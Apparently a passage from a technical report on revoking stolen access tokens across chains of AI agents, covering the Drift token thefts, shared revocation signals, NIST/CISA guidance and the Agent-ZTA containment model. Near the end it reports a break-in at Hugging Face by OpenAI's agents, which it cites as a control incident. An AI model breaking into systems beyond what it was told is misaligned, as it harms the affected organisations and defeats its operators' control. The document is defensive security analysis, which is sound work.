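Exchanged tokens also make revocation harder. When an agent trades one token for another that a different organisation accepts, the new token has its own issuer and expiry time. Revoking the old token does not revoke the new one unless somebody recorded the link and acts on it. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, argues more broadly that defenders can disable an account, replace a signing key or revoke a token and still leave the attacker with working access elsewhere.

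### A one-hour token and two exchanges

Suppose the hospital's records agent gets a token for the insurer at 14:00, valid for one hour. A thief copies it and orders a false ride. The claims agent and the booking agent are honest but don't know about the theft, so they process the order. At 14:50 the claims agent exchanges its authority for a one-hour token at the booking service. At 15:30 the booking agent does the same at the van operator, which in this example also accepts tokens. The hospital discovers the theft at 14:55.

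| Token accepted by | Issued | Stops working, with expiry alone | Stops working, with a signal sent at 14:55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 14:00 | 15:00 | 14:56 |
| Booking service | 14:50 | 15:50 | 14:57 |
| Van operator | 15:30 | 16:30 | Never issued |

If the organisations rely on expiry alone, the thief's order keeps some authority for 95 minutes after the hospital discovers the theft. A revocation signal that takes a minute to reach and take effect at each organisation cuts this to two minutes. The worst case for expiry is when each agent exchanges its token just before it expires. If every token lasts for time *L* and there are *n* exchanges, the last token then expires almost (*n* + 1)*L* after the first was issued, which is nearly three hours here.

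A simpler rule, that no server may issue a token that outlives the one it replaces, would help almost as much in this example. Every token would expire at 15:00, five minutes after the discovery, without any message between the organisations. But the booking agent would have only ten minutes to find a van, and a longer job would need new authority from the hospital. The rule would also have helped less if the hospital had discovered the theft at 14:10.

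### Making a stolen token less useful

AARC recommends a default lifetime of one hour and a minimum of 15 minutes for tokens that services check without contacting the issuer. The main theft at Cloudflare took less than a quarter of the minimum. The Drift intruder also stole refresh tokens, which renew access, so shorter-lived access tokens would have caused more renewal requests without locking the intruder out. Short lifetimes work best against a thief who has copied one token and cannot renew it.

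Restricting where a token works can prevent data theft altogether. Okta also used Drift, and the intruder tried to use one of Okta's tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity products, but this restriction is a Salesforce feature, so the account is not simply an advertisement.

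The same control would probably have protected many other customers, because Drift used a fixed set of addresses and the intruder connected from rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. Few companies had set it up. CyberScoop describes the work as manual, often laborious and dependent on input from every vendor in the chain. The need arose again within months, when tokens were stolen from the customer-management software Gainsight. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that this second theft began in late October and exposed the tokens of more than 200 organisations.

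Binding tokens to the agent's own key, through DPoP or mutual TLS, would also have made them useless to someone who copied only the tokens, whatever address they connected from. But this protection depends on where the agent keeps its key. Mandiant, the Google incident-response firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the intruder had taken secrets from environment variables, where programs often store passwords and keys. If Drift had kept its private keys there, the intruder could have stolen them along with the tokens. A hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key would have prevented copying. However, an intruder who controlled Drift's servers could still have used the module to sign requests, and would have connected from an approved address.

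### Signals between providers

The signal in the ride example needs a common format. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one service notify another that it has revoked a session or that a credential has changed. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* explains that one service acts as transmitter and the other as receiver. Two profiles define the events, with the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) covering changes to sessions and devices, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covering stolen accounts and credentials.

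All three specifications became final on 2 September 2025, two weeks after the Drift thefts ended. In March 2026, Kolhe still called the lack of coordinated revocation "a missing protocol", but also urged companies to adopt shared signals. The problem seems to be a lack of adoption rather than a missing protocol.

To know which tokens to cancel after a signal about the records agent, the insurer must have recorded that its authority at the booking service came from the records agent's token. The booking service needs a similar record for the van operator. If the insurer replaced the nurse's identifier with a random reference for privacy, it has to translate the signal before passing it on. If any organisation lacks these records, revocation stops there, and every token issued further along the chain remains valid until it expires.

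In September 2026, NIST and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, finalised their guidance on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance covers token lifetimes, revocation, logging and protection against the reuse of stolen tokens. It makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the signing keys, issuing tokens securely and offering security settings, and customers responsible for configuring those settings and reviewing permissions. Okta escaped because its provider, Salesforce, offered the address restriction and Okta turned it on.

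The guidance also covers a worse case, in which the attacker steals the key that signs tokens. NIST cites foreign attackers who used a stolen commercial signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Revoking the forged tokens one by one doesn't stop the attacker, who can make more. The provider has to replace the key, and every service that trusted the old one has to stop accepting it.

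The guidance mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one. The API keys that Drift's customers had to revoke themselves are outside that main focus. KPMG's summary of the earlier draft said that guidance tailored to AI agents would follow.

### Agent-ZTA

Revoking all of an agent's access can block legitimate work when the agent does several jobs. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a November paper from the Islamic University of Madinah, proposes restricting only the part of a delegation chain that a security problem affects. ZTA stands for zero trust architecture, in which systems verify each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

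The model separates what an agent has permission to do from what it may do at the moment. Let *D* be the set of actions delegated to an agent along a particular path, and *E*(*t*) the set it may use at time *t*. Then

*E*(*t*) = *D* ∩ *C*(*t*) ∩ *K*(*t*)

*C*(*t*) contains the actions allowed on that branch of the work, which may be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. *K*(*t*) contains the actions that the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. The intersection contains nothing outside *D*, so no security report, true or false, can give an agent extra authority.

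Each protected request goes to an enforcement point outside the language model. A separate decision program verifies the agent and its delegation path, checks that the action is in *D*, and looks up which agents higher in the chain matter for this action. It then reads their latest security reports and the branch's mode, and allows the action only if every condition holds.

Khan and Syed work through a chain of a user and three agents with permission to read and write. The same cases look like this for the booking agent, if it may view and change a ride and the policy makes the records agent's condition relevant only to changes:

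| Situation | View the ride | Change the ride |
|---|---|---|
| All agents normal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Records agent reported as degraded | Allowed | Refused |
| Report on the records agent missing or too old | Allowed | Refused |
| Booking agent has read a hostile page, so this ride is in jail mode | Allowed if the jail policy lists it | Refused |
| An agent outside this chain reported as degraded | Allowed | Allowed |

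In the second row, the effects pass down the chain. The booking agent loses a permission because of an event at the hospital, even though its own token is still valid. In the fourth row, the effects pass up the chain. The claims agent's actions on this ride also need fresh decisions, because they may depend on what the booking agent reported. The claims agent can continue with other patients' rides that do not depend on the affected branch.

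The paper contains no experiments and no measurements, such as how long each decision takes. Its five security properties follow from the definitions, and the worked cases show what the rules imply. Khan and Syed acknowledge that only a direct comparison could show whether the model improves on a well-configured system that already takes the chain into account.

The model also depends on something else to detect the compromise and report it correctly. Detection was the hardest part of the Drift case. Mandiant dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025, about five months before Salesloft revoked the tokens. During those months, Agent-ZTA would have received no report and would have allowed every request within Drift's permissions. It also cannot stop an operation already in progress, such as a three-minute export.

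Khan and Syed assume a trusted decision program with authentic records of the whole delegation path. They do not explain how organisations that each run one of these programs, such as the hospital and the insurer, would cooperate to keep their records consistent.

### False alarms and foreign signals

Salesforce's precautionary decision to disconnect all Salesloft products disrupted customers' work for about ten days. Their sales activity did not reach Salesforce, automated rules that relied on this data did not run, and forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application. Agent-ZTA's branch rule would have disconnected Drift and left the main application running.

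But on 28 August nobody had established how far the breach extended. Salesloft had earlier told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were unaffected, but that day Google found that the breach extended to email. Salesforce's broad cut-off was reasonable until Mandiant had verified the separation between the two products. An organisation needs good evidence of what the intruder could reach before it can contain a breach narrowly.

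False alarms also add up along a chain. If five agents each independently trigger a false alarm on 2% of days, and the policy treats all five as relevant, false alarms interrupt the work on 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of days. Agent-ZTA refuses an action when a required report is missing, so an outage at one organisation's monitoring service has the same effect as an alarm.

Accepting revocation signals also gives another domain power over the hospital's work. The insurer could report the records agent as compromised by mistake or during a billing dispute. An attacker who took over the insurer's transmitter could halt discharges at every partner hospital without opening a chart. The attacker could also suppress a real warning or falsely signal that the danger had passed.

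The hospital can limit this power by deciding in advance what each partner's signal may affect. A signal from the booking service could block requests that come through that service, but not a nurse's access to charts. The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Holding back a document for an hour usually does little harm, so the hospital could do that automatically. Cancelling a confirmed ride may strand a patient at the door, so a member of staff should phone the insurer first. The hospital should check any report that the insurer's agent is safe again before restoring access to sensitive documents.

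### Telling the organisations affected

The people who have to clean up after a breach need an explanation as well as automatic signals. Nobody notified Elastic, a software company that used Drift, that the breach had affected it, but it investigated anyway and reports finding one exposed email account. Cloudflare heard from its suppliers after three days and told its own customers ten days later, once it had analysed the stolen tickets. It could have sent those customers a brief warning earlier, telling them to replace any password they had put in a ticket, and followed up with the details.

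In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance also recommends that organisations build ways to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and open a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. With such a channel, a van operator that noticed strange bookings could warn the insurer before the insurer's own monitoring detected the problem.

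The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this definition, but the Drift thefts do not, because a human intruder directed them. A prompt injection would not fit either. The guidance's practices would still be useful after a token theft, but they are voluntary and were written for a different kind of event. If a hospital wants its insurer to report stolen credentials within an hour and supply logs showing what the thief opened, it has to put both requirements in the contract.
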